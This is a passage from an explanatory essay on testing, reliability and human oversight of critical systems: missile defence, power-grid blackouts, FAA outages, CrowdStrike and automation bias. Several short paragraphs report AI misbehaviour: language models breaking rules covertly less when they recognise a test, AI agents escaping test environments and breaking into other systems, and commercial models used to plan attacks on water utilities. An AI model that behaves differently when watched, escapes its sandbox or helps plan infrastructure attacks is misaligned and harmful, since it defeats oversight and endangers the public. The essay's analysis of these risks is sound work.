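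The Eastport panel compared this with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody has tested in a war either. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners assume that about 80 per cent of the force would hit theirs, because one missile's failure doesn't normally cause another's.

This argument holds only if the satellites' failures are unrelated, and separating the satellites doesn't guarantee that. Suppose that 100 interceptors each have an 80 per cent chance of a hit. If their failures are unrelated, about 80 will hit, and almost certainly between 68 and 92. Now suppose that they all run the same program, which works on four days out of five and fails whenever the sun is at a certain angle. In a battle, the sun is at the same angle for all of them, so either all of them hit or none do. The average is still 80. Testing one interceptor at a time on 20 different days would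 give about 16 hits in both cases, so such tests can't distinguish them. A looser design deals with faults in coordination, but not with faults that the groups have in common.

### Do engineers ever test the worst case?

In a message to an online forum on computer risks, *Re: Predicting system reliability*, Henry Spencer pointed out that people rely on many things that nobody has tested in the worst conditions (Spencer, 1991). No airline has flown a new plane through the worst turbulence imaginable, and builders do not wait for the storm of the century before letting people into an office block. None of the systems for fighting a nuclear war, including those credited with keeping the peace, had faced a nuclear attack. Engineers extrapolate from milder tests, and in Spencer's view people who demand a test of the worst case often want the project cancelled without saying so.

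Spencer was right about wings and buildings, where a small change in the load makes a small change in the result. One of his own examples shows that software can behave differently. A chip manufacturer ran its simulations at night, and the sudden load on its computers exposed a fault in their operating system. The fault only mattered if an interruption arrived within a window of about 100 nanoseconds. The code was already in wide use, and earlier, lighter loads had not exposed the problem. Engineers can still extrapolate from software tests, but they need some argument that the program handles heavy loads in the same way as light ones.

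### Which premises survive?

Size alone no longer looks like an obstacle, since programs with tens of millions of lines are now common. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, matched its specification. That is many times longer than anything Parnas had seen proved, though tiny compared with a battle-management system. His objection about specifications still holds, because better proof techniques do not help anyone predict what the enemy's decoys will look like.

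The premise about repair holds for a single massive attack but not for a longer war, since the army could correct even the Patriot's clock within weeks of the first report. The other two premises, that the enemy is unknown and that no realistic trial is possible, still hold for any defence against a large nuclear attack, although the Eastport design makes the untested part smaller.

How much testing matters depends on what the defence is for. Frederick Brooks, a software engineer who thought existing methods could produce the SDI software, asked how good was good enough. If the Soviet Union fired 10,000 warheads and the defence stopped 99.9 per cent, ten would still get through, which would be a failure by Reagan's standard. But the Eastport panel expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, and a defence of unknown quality may be enough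 for that. Parnas answered that "good enough" had to include knowing that the system would not fail catastrophically. His argument is better than McCarthy's and the panel's if a country means to give up its deterrent, but weaker if it means to keep it.

Congress's technical advisers mostly sided with Parnas. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), the result of a two-year study, found no way to ensure that the software would not fail catastrophically when first used (quoted in Adams). Officials in the programme also recognised the difficulty. The final report of the *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative* found that the testing technology they could expect fell short of what the system needed.

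### How many trials are enough?

The amount of evidence that a clean test record provides can be worked out exactly. Suppose that a system has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

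(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. The same calculation applies to hours of continuous running. Designers of aircraft controls often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this by testing, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take some 340,000 years with one system or 340 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

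Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) that testing would take too long, even if testers repaired the faults they found and projected the improvement forward. In an experiment they cite, one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trends for six such programs to a failure chance of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. Depending on the program, the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing to appear. Each fault takes longer to find than the one before because the remaining faults are rarer. This calculation also assumes that repairs do no harm, whereas analysts cited by Adams put the chance that a repair introduces a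 new error at 5 to 50 per cent.

A related result comes from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If you start with no idea of the failure rate, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t/(t + s).

On its record alone, a system that has run for ten years without failure has only an even chance of doing so for another ten. To be 99.9 per cent sure of the next ten years, you would need almost 10,000 years without failure. Other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record for similar systems, can raise these odds, but someone then has to justify how much weight to give it.

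These limits matter most when the required reliability is extreme. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says that only relatively modest levels can be claimed with scientific justification. Such levels are still useful for many machines.

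A missile defence has two requirements of this kind. It must not fire at the wrong thing on any ordinary day, and it must work in an attack. Ten years without a mistaken launch rule out only a rate above 0.3 a year, or about one mistake every three years. That is weak evidence for a system that could start a war, but it grows stronger with each further year without a mistake. For the second requirement, testers need only about 30 successes in a row to show that the defence works at least 90 per cent of the time. But those trials would have to resemble the attacks that might really come, and the calculation cannot show whether they do.

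### Simulation, redundancy and gradual use

Simulation can run an enormous number of trials, which helps most with systems that rarely make decisions. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet the one-in-a-billion target for a ten-hour flight. Testing to the same target would take 16 months for a system that made one decision a day, such as a program that chose a cloud for seeding, if a computer could test each decision in a tenth of a second. The tester still has to know the right answer in each simulated case, and the simulated clouds have to behave like real ones. The second requirement was the problem with the perfect-model experiments on weather control.

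The Eastport panel also wanted to feed simulated attacks through the deployed system, to test the equipment as well as the software. These tests find faults that a separate simulator would miss, such as a link that fails under load. They also create the hazard seen at NORAD in 1979, when exercise data reached live screens.

Redundancy seems to offer a shortcut. Let three teams write the same program separately, and let the system act on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about

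3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

A controller running once a second would then have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They ran 27 versions of a program on the same million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs, but versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Separate teams seem to find the same parts of a problem hard. A voting system may still be much better than a single program, but a test without failures can't show how much better. If shared failures happen once in ten million hours, a test lasting a hundred years has about an 8 per cent chance of catching one.

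Operators can also introduce a system gradually. For a season, they might let a program recommend which clouds to seed while forecasters make the decisions, then compare the two. If the forecasters review 500 recommendations and find nothing dangerous, the rate of dangerous ones is probably below 0.6 per cent. This evidence is better than a simulation can give because the clouds are real, but it covers only the kinds of weather that occurred that season and the level of authority the program had. Similarly, years of trials beside human officers could show how often a missile-warning program raises false alarms, but not how it would perform in an attack.

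Designers therefore rarely rely on test results alone. They may add a separate, simpler monitor that can overrule the main program, and assemble the different kinds of evidence into a written safety case.

### Storms that the model has never seen

Learned systems avoid one of Parnas's objections, since nobody has to write down rules for recognising a warhead if there are enough examples to learn from. But a test score is an average over the situations in the test, so it can be high even if the system does badly outside those examples. A weather model that fails on every extremely violent storm can still pass 99.99 per cent of its test cases if such storms make up one in 10,000 of them.

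This is distribution shift, and a team led by Qiang Sun and Pedram Hassanzadeh at the University of Chicago created it on purpose in 2025. Their paper, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, asks whether a model that has seen only weaker storms can forecast the strongest. (A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the records.) They used FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from a reconstruction of past global weather, and trained separate versions on the years 1979 to 2015:

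- one with all the data
- one without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, those with sustained winds of at least 178 km/h
- versions without these storms in just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific.

They then tested each version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately. Sun said that it predicted that a storm was coming, but always something like a Category 2. A city that relied on it would prepare for too weak a storm.

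All the versions predicted global weather about equally well, so a buyer comparing their ordinary scores would have had no reason to prefer the one trained on the full data. The team found the difference only because it knew which storms it had removed from the training data, and nobody using a real system has a list of what is missing.

The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one region did better, showing some skill there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The model could therefore generalize to a new place but not to a new intensity. Only one model and one kind of extreme were tested, although the team expects the result to hold for other models that learn in a similar way. A possible remedy is to add simulated extreme storms to the training data, but the model would then again depend on the quality of a simulation.

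In missile defence, unlike weather forecasting, an enemy can deliberately create cases that the system has never encountered. The enemy has every reason to look for such a missile path or decoy, and to keep it hidden until it is needed. Parnas's first premise therefore applies to a learned system at least as strongly as to the programs he had in mind.

Retraining can make a model worse at something it used to do well, so successes from before retraining no longer count in full towards n. Some recent language models are also harder to test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that these models covertly broke rules less often when they recognised that they were being tested.

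### Testing Golden Dome

The United States is again planning a missile defence with weapons in orbit. An executive order of January 2025 called for space-based interceptors as part of a defence against ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles. That May, President Donald Trump gave the project, now called Golden Dome, a budget of $175 billion and said it would be fully operational by the end of his term, in January 2029.

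It will build on existing defences, which the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency tests piece by piece. The agency fires an interceptor at a real target in some tests, and in others tracks a real target and simulates the rest. In June 2025, for example, it announced that a new radar in Alaska had tracked a long-range missile target over the northern Pacific before a simulated engagement. The agency also runs simulated attacks through the actual command computers on the ground, much as the Eastport panel recommended.

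The interceptors in Alaska and California that defend the United States against long-range missiles have hit their targets in a little over half of about 20 tests since 1999. With so few tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, even if the tests had all been alike, and the Missile Defense Agency changed the interceptors and the targets along the way. GAO reported in 2020 that the agency had carried out only 37 per cent of its planned annual testing as originally scheduled over the previous decade, because of late development, shortages of targets and test ranges, and changes of purpose.

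In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the Pentagon office that independently oversees weapons testing to 46 staff, about half its previous size. In his memo, he presented the cut as a way to remove duplicated work. It leaves fewer independent people to judge whether simulated attacks on Golden Dome are realistic. Flight tests cannot establish this, since even a successful one uses targets and decoys that the United States chose based on what its intelligence agencies believe about Russian and Chinese ones.

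## Why can a small fault spread so far?

A missile defence can still fail as a whole when every part has passed its own tests, because the parts affect one another. Charles Perrow, whose theory Sagan tested on the records of nuclear forces, wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) about this general problem. His main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where several small faults, each of a kind engineers knew about, combined in a way the operators could not understand.

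Pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. A reading from another instrument led them to think the reactor held too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do, and about half of the core melted.

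### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and how much slack is between them. On an assembly line, the interactions are mostly linear. Each station affects the next, so a breakdown is easy to locate. Interactions are complex when parts also affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't see directly, for example because two parts share a pipe or a power supply.

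Coupling is loose if the parts can wait for each other or replace each other. When a lecturer falls ill, a university can postpone the class. Tight coupling is a link so direct and fast that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow's own chart placed some familiar systems roughly like this:

| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Loose coupling | Post offices, most factories | Universities, research firms |
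| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids | Nuclear plants, military early warning |

Perrow held that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have accidents that no precaution could have ruled out. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, though they may be rare. One reason precautions fall short is that nobody can check every combination of parts. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts and 166 million sets of three. Adding safety devices can make things worse, since each brings new parts and connections. Perrow also thought that operators of such systems face contradictory demands. They need the freedom to investigate and improvise when they meet an unfamiliar combination of faults, but tight coupling leaves no time for this and requires drilled responses decided in advance.

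### The high-reliability reply

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that looked like exceptions. They observed US air traffic controllers, the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric, and the crews of two navy aircraft carriers. All ran complicated, fast-moving operations with very few serious accidents.

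On the carriers, decisions normally followed rank. But in a dangerous moment, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing. Crews also trained constantly and could report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. So an organisation could be centralised at one moment and decentralised the next, which Perrow had thought impossible. Later writers turned these habits into a list of principles. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from NLR, a US government energy laboratory, includes three of them: deference to expertise, sensitivity to operations and commitment to resilience.

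The evidence on both sides has gaps. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it couldn't show that less reliable ones lacked the same habits. Carrier crews also practise in real operations every day they are flying, whereas the staff of a missile-warning centre can't practise on real attacks. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so decades without an accident would not refute it. Near misses like those Sagan found in the nuclear forces support Perrow, although a supporter of the Berkeley group could reply that the safeguards worked.

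A more useful question about a particular accident is whether somebody already had the information to prevent it. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins asked this about Three Mile Island. The same type of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the cooling, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. If that explains the accident, the failure was in passing on information, which better organisation can correct.

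### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history began with an overgrown tree and a stalled computer program. *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, is the main record and mostly concerns the control rooms of FirstEnergy and MISO. FirstEnergy ran the high-voltage grid in northern Ohio, and MISO, an organisation based in Indiana, monitored reliability in FirstEnergy's area and 36 others.

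Grid operators follow a rule called N−1, which requires the system to survive the loss of its most important component. After a loss, they have 30 minutes to adjust the system so that it could survive another. The rule matters because when a line disconnects, its current moves at once to the remaining lines, which heat up, stretch and sag. A line that sags into a tree short-circuits, and automatic equipment disconnects it too.

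| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12.15 | | MISO's computer model no longer matches its measurements, because it lacks the news that a line is out of service |
| 13.07 | | A MISO analyst gets the model working but forgets to switch its automatic runs back on |
| 13.31 | The Eastlake 5 generator near Cleveland (597 MW) shuts down | FirstEnergy does not check what a further loss would do |
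| 14.02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and disconnects | MISO's model still treats the line as working |
| 14.14 | | FirstEnergy's alarms stop |
| 14.54 | | FirstEnergy's main and backup alarm servers have now both failed |
| 15.05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line disconnects | FirstEnergy does not notice |
| 15.32 | The Hanna–Juniper line disconnects | |
| 15.41 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects | MISO's analysis works again |
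| 16.06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the cascade begins | |

The alarm program should have sounded and flashed whenever important equipment changed for the worse. Its manufacturer later traced the failure to a rare fault in which two processes tried to change the same data at once. The program stalled, unprocessed messages piled up, and the main server failed. The backup server then took over the stalled program along with everything else, and failed 13 minutes later.

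According to the Task Force, nobody in FirstEnergy's control room realized for over an hour that the computers weren't working properly. The company's computer staff knew and were trying to repair them. The operators had no procedure for checking their monitoring tools and no second set to compare them with, so when no alarms appeared, they couldn't tell whether the grid was healthy or the alarm system had failed.

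MISO should have provided a second check on FirstEnergy's system. The Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on that system, but after the line was lost, MISO's model no longer matched the measurements and could not reach a solution. At 15.09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem. A MISO operator wrongly told him that it was in service, and 20 minutes passed before anyone telephoned a neighbouring organisation to check. A tree in southern Ohio had therefore disabled a warning about northern Ohio without disturbing the electricity there. This is the kind of hidden connection that Perrow meant by complex interaction.

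From 15.05 the system could no longer survive the loss of certain single components, and FirstEnergy had about an hour to act. When investigators simulated the same situation with Eastlake 5 still generating, the overloads above emergency limits did not occur. Even so, the Task Force considered the computer failures and tree contacts more important than the loss of the generator.

After 16.06 operators could do nothing useful. Power that could no longer reach Cleveland by its usual paths surged through Michigan and Ontario. Automatic devices disconnected lines that seemed to have a fault, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. Most of these devices protected their own equipment as designed, but each disconnection put more strain on the rest of the grid. The cascade was largely over by 16.13. It affected an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario (U.S.-Canada Power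 System Outage Task Force, *Interim Report*, 2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

Most of Quebec kept its electricity. Its links to the surrounding grid convert the current to direct current and back, so sudden disturbances pass through them much less easily. The drawback is that Quebec can't instantly draw extra power through these links when one of its own power stations fails. Engineers often couple systems tightly so that the parts can support each other, and loosening the coupling gives up that support.

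This blackout gives each of the two schools some support. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into its lines and had no backup monitoring, and the Task Force thought that clear, mandatory standards might have prevented the blackout from starting, which favours the Berkeley group. But once the blackout had started, it spread across eight states in seven minutes, too fast for people to keep up, however well trained.

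### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was faster still. At 12.32 and 57 seconds, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in the Spanish province of Granada. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost 727 megawatts, and a second after that five provinces lost another 928. These times come from *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, on the official investigation by 49 experts. According to Digital Substation, the whole peninsula was without power within 32 seconds of the loss in Granada.

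High voltage caused the blackout in Spain, and it had never before led to a European blackout of this kind. In an alternating-current grid, some current flows back and forth without delivering any net energy. This is called reactive power, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Many of the Spanish generators had been absorbing reactive power, so when they disconnected, the voltage rose. It passed the level at which other generators disconnect to protect themselves, and when they did, the voltage rose again.

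Spain's margin was thin to begin with. It let the voltage of its main grid reach 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect. Other protections failed to help for separate reasons:

- Solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was doing.
- Some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than the rules asked for, and it cost them nothing.
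- Operators had to connect the devices that absorb surplus reactive power by hand. They had disconnected some during earlier swings in the grid, when the voltage was low, and about 58 per cent of the capacity was connected at 12.32. There was no time to add the rest.

Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers in an emergency, started in both countries. But engineers had designed it for the opposite problem, a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further.

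Digital Substation reports that all the operators' calculations that morning had shown the Spanish grid to be secure under the N−1 rule. Unlike FirstEnergy in Ohio, which had unknowingly broken the rule, Spain had followed it. Its grid still failed because N−1 covers one loss at a time and the high voltage hit many generators together. The Spanish case is therefore closer to what Perrow described. However, ENTSO-E also found that many generators' protection settings didn't meet the requirements, and that the remedies were already technically feasible.

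AI caused neither blackout. FirstEnergy's alarm program was conventional software, and the European panel listed no AI system among the causes. But both blackouts show that an AI system with real authority over a grid might have little time to act, and that its supervisors might see little of what was happening.

### Why a backup can fail with the original

FirstEnergy's two servers, its three power lines over untrimmed trees and the Spanish generators all suffered common-mode failures, in which supposedly separate parts fail at the same time from one shared cause.

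Suppose that a safety system has two channels, each of which fails once in every 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together in

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

of demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both becomes

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011,

or roughly once in 1,000. The backup is about ten times less useful than it looked, although nine-tenths of the failures are still independent. A third channel of the same kind hardly helps. It lowers the figure from 0.00108 to 0.0010007, whereas three independent channels would fail together only once in a million demands. Beyond the second channel, money is better spent on removing the shared cause.

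It can be hard to tell in advance whether a backup is really separate. In September 2025, both main airports in Dallas stopped flights for about five hours. American Airlines said two fibre-optic cables had been cut, one on the primary data path and one on the secondary. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also blamed a contractor, L3Harris, for not making sure the redundancy worked. The two cuts may have had different causes, but a backup can't take over if it has already failed without anyone noticing.

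A larger failure followed on 13 November 2026, when the FAA halted departures across the United States for nearly five hours. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the preliminary explanation that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress. Bedford said an L3Harris technician was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and didn't know that the primary fibre line had a fault. When the router wouldn't configure itself properly, the technician forced the installation through, and the router sent a flood of signals over the backup copper line into the rest of the network. L3Harris instead stresses an incompatibility between two types of router, but it agrees that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network.

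The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the problem at times affected both primary and backup lines. Bedford called the problem a "dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. Iseminger's *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause* reports that he also said investigators had found no evidence of anything related to AI.

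Most of the damage was to flight schedules. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air and all landed safely, partly because some frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Air traffic is also loosely coupled at one important point, since a plane that hasn't taken off can wait, whereas power grids have very little equivalent slack.

### One model, many operators

Separate companies can share a fault by buying the same product. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a small file to help the software recognise attacks. The file required 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software looked for the missing one, it read from the wrong part of memory, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had stayed hidden because earlier files had not depended on the 21st item, and a bug in CrowdStrike's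 checking program let the new file through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres around the world. An ordinary risk assessment would not have found any connection between these organisations.

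An AI model that many infrastructure operators used would create the same exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 grid companies each let an AI system control 300 megawatts of demand, that each system makes a serious mistake on one day in 1,000, and that the grid keeps 1,000 megawatts in reserve. The reserve can cover three mistakes at once, but not four. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of four or more on the same day is about

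4,845 × (1/1,000)⁴ ≈ 5 in a billion,

where 4,845 is the number of ways to pick four companies out of 20. That is once in more than 500,000 years. If all 20 run the same model and it goes wrong everywhere at once, the grid loses control of 6,000 megawatts on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years. Even if only a tenth of the mistakes are shared, it happens about once in 27 years.

As with the interceptors that all ran one program, separate records would not reveal the danger, because each company would see one bad day in 1,000 in all three cases. No company would gain much from paying extra for a less popular model. The shared cause could be a bad update, a faulty data feed, or a kind of weather missing from the training data, like the strong cyclones that researchers removed from FourCastNet's.

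US grid security rules currently bar operators from using cloud services, according to NLR, whose slides propose a language model that would run on the operator's premises or even on a laptop. Running the model locally would prevent a failure at one data centre from disabling every control room, but all the copies would still have the same weaknesses.

A shared model also has advantages, since more users will find more of its faults and a single correction can repair every copy. These advantages may well outweigh the danger for common, mild faults, but not for a fault that first appears everywhere at about the same time.

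### RAND's simulated grid

Operators who use AI might also disrupt a grid by reacting to one another, even if they share no fault. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, presents RAND simulations of a grid with a growing number of AI users.

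The paper adapts an existing mathematical game. Generating companies choose how much power to produce, and companies known as load aggregators choose how much demand to serve. Each earns a payoff, less a heavy penalty if total production and consumption don't match. At each step the program picks one operator at random and lets it change its choice, unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. The probability that it picks an action a is

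exp(T × u(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(T × u(b)) over every available action b,

where u is the payoff of an action and T sets how strongly the operator prefers high payoffs. Bad actions are unlikely, but never impossible.

Tapia and colleagues tested four advantages that AI might bring, one at a time: a wider choice of actions, more frequent decisions, fewer lost connections and a stronger preference for the best action. For each advantage, they varied the number of AI users from one to twelve per type of operator, and ran every setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

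Only the wider choice of actions caused trouble. In this version, operators with AI could pick any possible action, while operators without it could pick only actions close to their current one. With few AI users, the combined payoff climbed slowly towards its best level, near zero. With more AI users, it climbed faster, but a growing number of runs then dropped towards a stable level of around −4.5 million. No baseline run that settled at that level recovered. The drops began at around six AI users of each type, though the paper is not quite consistent about this.

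Under the formula, an operator with more possible blunders is more likely to make one. Suppose that an operator has one good action and that each possible blunder is a thousandth as likely as that action. It blunders about 0.5 per cent of the time if five blunders are available and about 9 per cent of the time if 100 are, and the extra blunders can be much larger. The next operator to move may be the wrong type to correct the error, or may have reached its limits, and it may make another error.

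The paper describes operators without AI more favourably than RAND's public summary does. They made small choices, so their mistakes were also small, and they seemed to steady the system. When the team also limited the AI users to nearby actions, the runs settled at about −970,000, which is worse than the best results with few AI users but well above the level other runs fell to.

This is a thin basis for predictions about a real grid. The result rests on 350 runs of one algorithm, and the team could not fully reproduce the results of the original game. Their baseline, in which every operator had the full choice of actions, also drifted to the bad level, so the finding is more about wide choices combined with occasional errors than about AI. A low payoff also doesn't mean a blackout, because the model leaves out the voltage surges and automatic disconnections that brought down Spain's grid.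 The result does give one reason for caution about early trials. A few AI users may do well because most of the operators around them still move in small steps, and the trial won't show what happens when those operators have AI too.

### Intruders use the same connections

Any link that can carry a fault can also carry an attack. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the program probably arrived on portable drives. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Like FirstEnergy's staff, the operators didn't know that anything was wrong, but in this case the problem had been hidden from them deliberately. Stuxnet also spread to around 100,000 computers elsewhere, where it did little harm because it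 was designed to target one specific set of equipment.

An attack in Mexico in January 2026 took a more ordinary route, from the office network towards the machinery. Smart Water Magazine's *Cybersecurity firm Dragos finds AI models helped attackers* reports that intruders seriously compromised the office computers of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area, then tried to reach its operational technology. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how they used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI to help plan the operation and analyse what they found. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that they did not get into the operational controls.

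The study in that headline comes from Frenos, a security company with a commercial interest in the threat. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans against simulated water and power systems in about 90 per cent of attempts. The researchers had given them the information they needed, and the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. Frenos itself says the tests do not show that AI can find targets or carry out such attacks without human direction.

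Two other incidents in 2026 were hard to classify as either faults or attacks. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, called these near misses for infrastructure and said the break-ins were side effects of the agents pursuing another goal. He warned that AI can exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an intrusion and recover from it. His company sells to those operators, but the slow recovery is plausible because a utility can't easily shut down a running plant to repair its software.

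Giving an AI system authority over equipment opens another route for an intruder. The system might need weather forecasts and prices from the office network to decide when to cut demand, as well as a link to the controllers. That would connect two networks that most utilities try to keep apart. If the system can act alone, an intruder might not even have to reach the controllers, because a false forecast or price may be enough to make the system send a harmful command with its own valid permissions.

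## Can a person in charge catch the machine's mistakes?

If a person has to approve each command, they might stop a harmful one, whether from an intruder or a fault. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this safeguard is weaker than it looks. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. By an irony she meant a result directly opposite to what people might expect. For example, designers automate partly because they consider operators unreliable, but then rely on the same operators whenever the automation fails.

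### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with those they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to handle the designers' mistakes. A program that picked clouds for seeding, for example, would handle ordinary clouds and leave the unusual ones to the forecaster.

The operator also gets worse at these tasks. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshot and had to correct themselves. This skill fades without use, as does knowledge of how the plant behaves, so someone who has watched an automatic plant for years may be a beginner again when they have to take over. By then something has usually gone wrong, and the job needs more skill than normal. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) similarly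 reports that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking skills they need in unexpected situations.

Better automation gives operators less practice at handling failures. If an automatic controller fails once in 10,000 hours, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year will face a failure about every five and a half years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

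Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. When FirstEnergy's alarm system failed in Ohio in 2003, nobody in the control room noticed for over an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller that holds the water level steady will pump in more water, and the operator will see a normal level until the pump reaches its limit.

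Anyone who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge mentions operators of manual plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A national leader just woken by a missile alarm can't do that.

She thought checking the computer's decisions was a more serious problem. A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person and take more factors into account, so a person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear why that judgement should decide which results to accept. She proposed making the computer use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.

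### Automation bias in the laboratory

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, but in the 1990s two American psychologists, Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, began to measure automation bias by counting two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, and errors of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine despite other evidence against it.

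Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watch gauges and a map, and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automatic aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

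| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Correct responses, out of the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | none to follow |

Students with the aid caught about 59 per cent of its omissions and only 35 per cent of its wrong instructions. On average they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, but this general doubt did not make them check it often enough.

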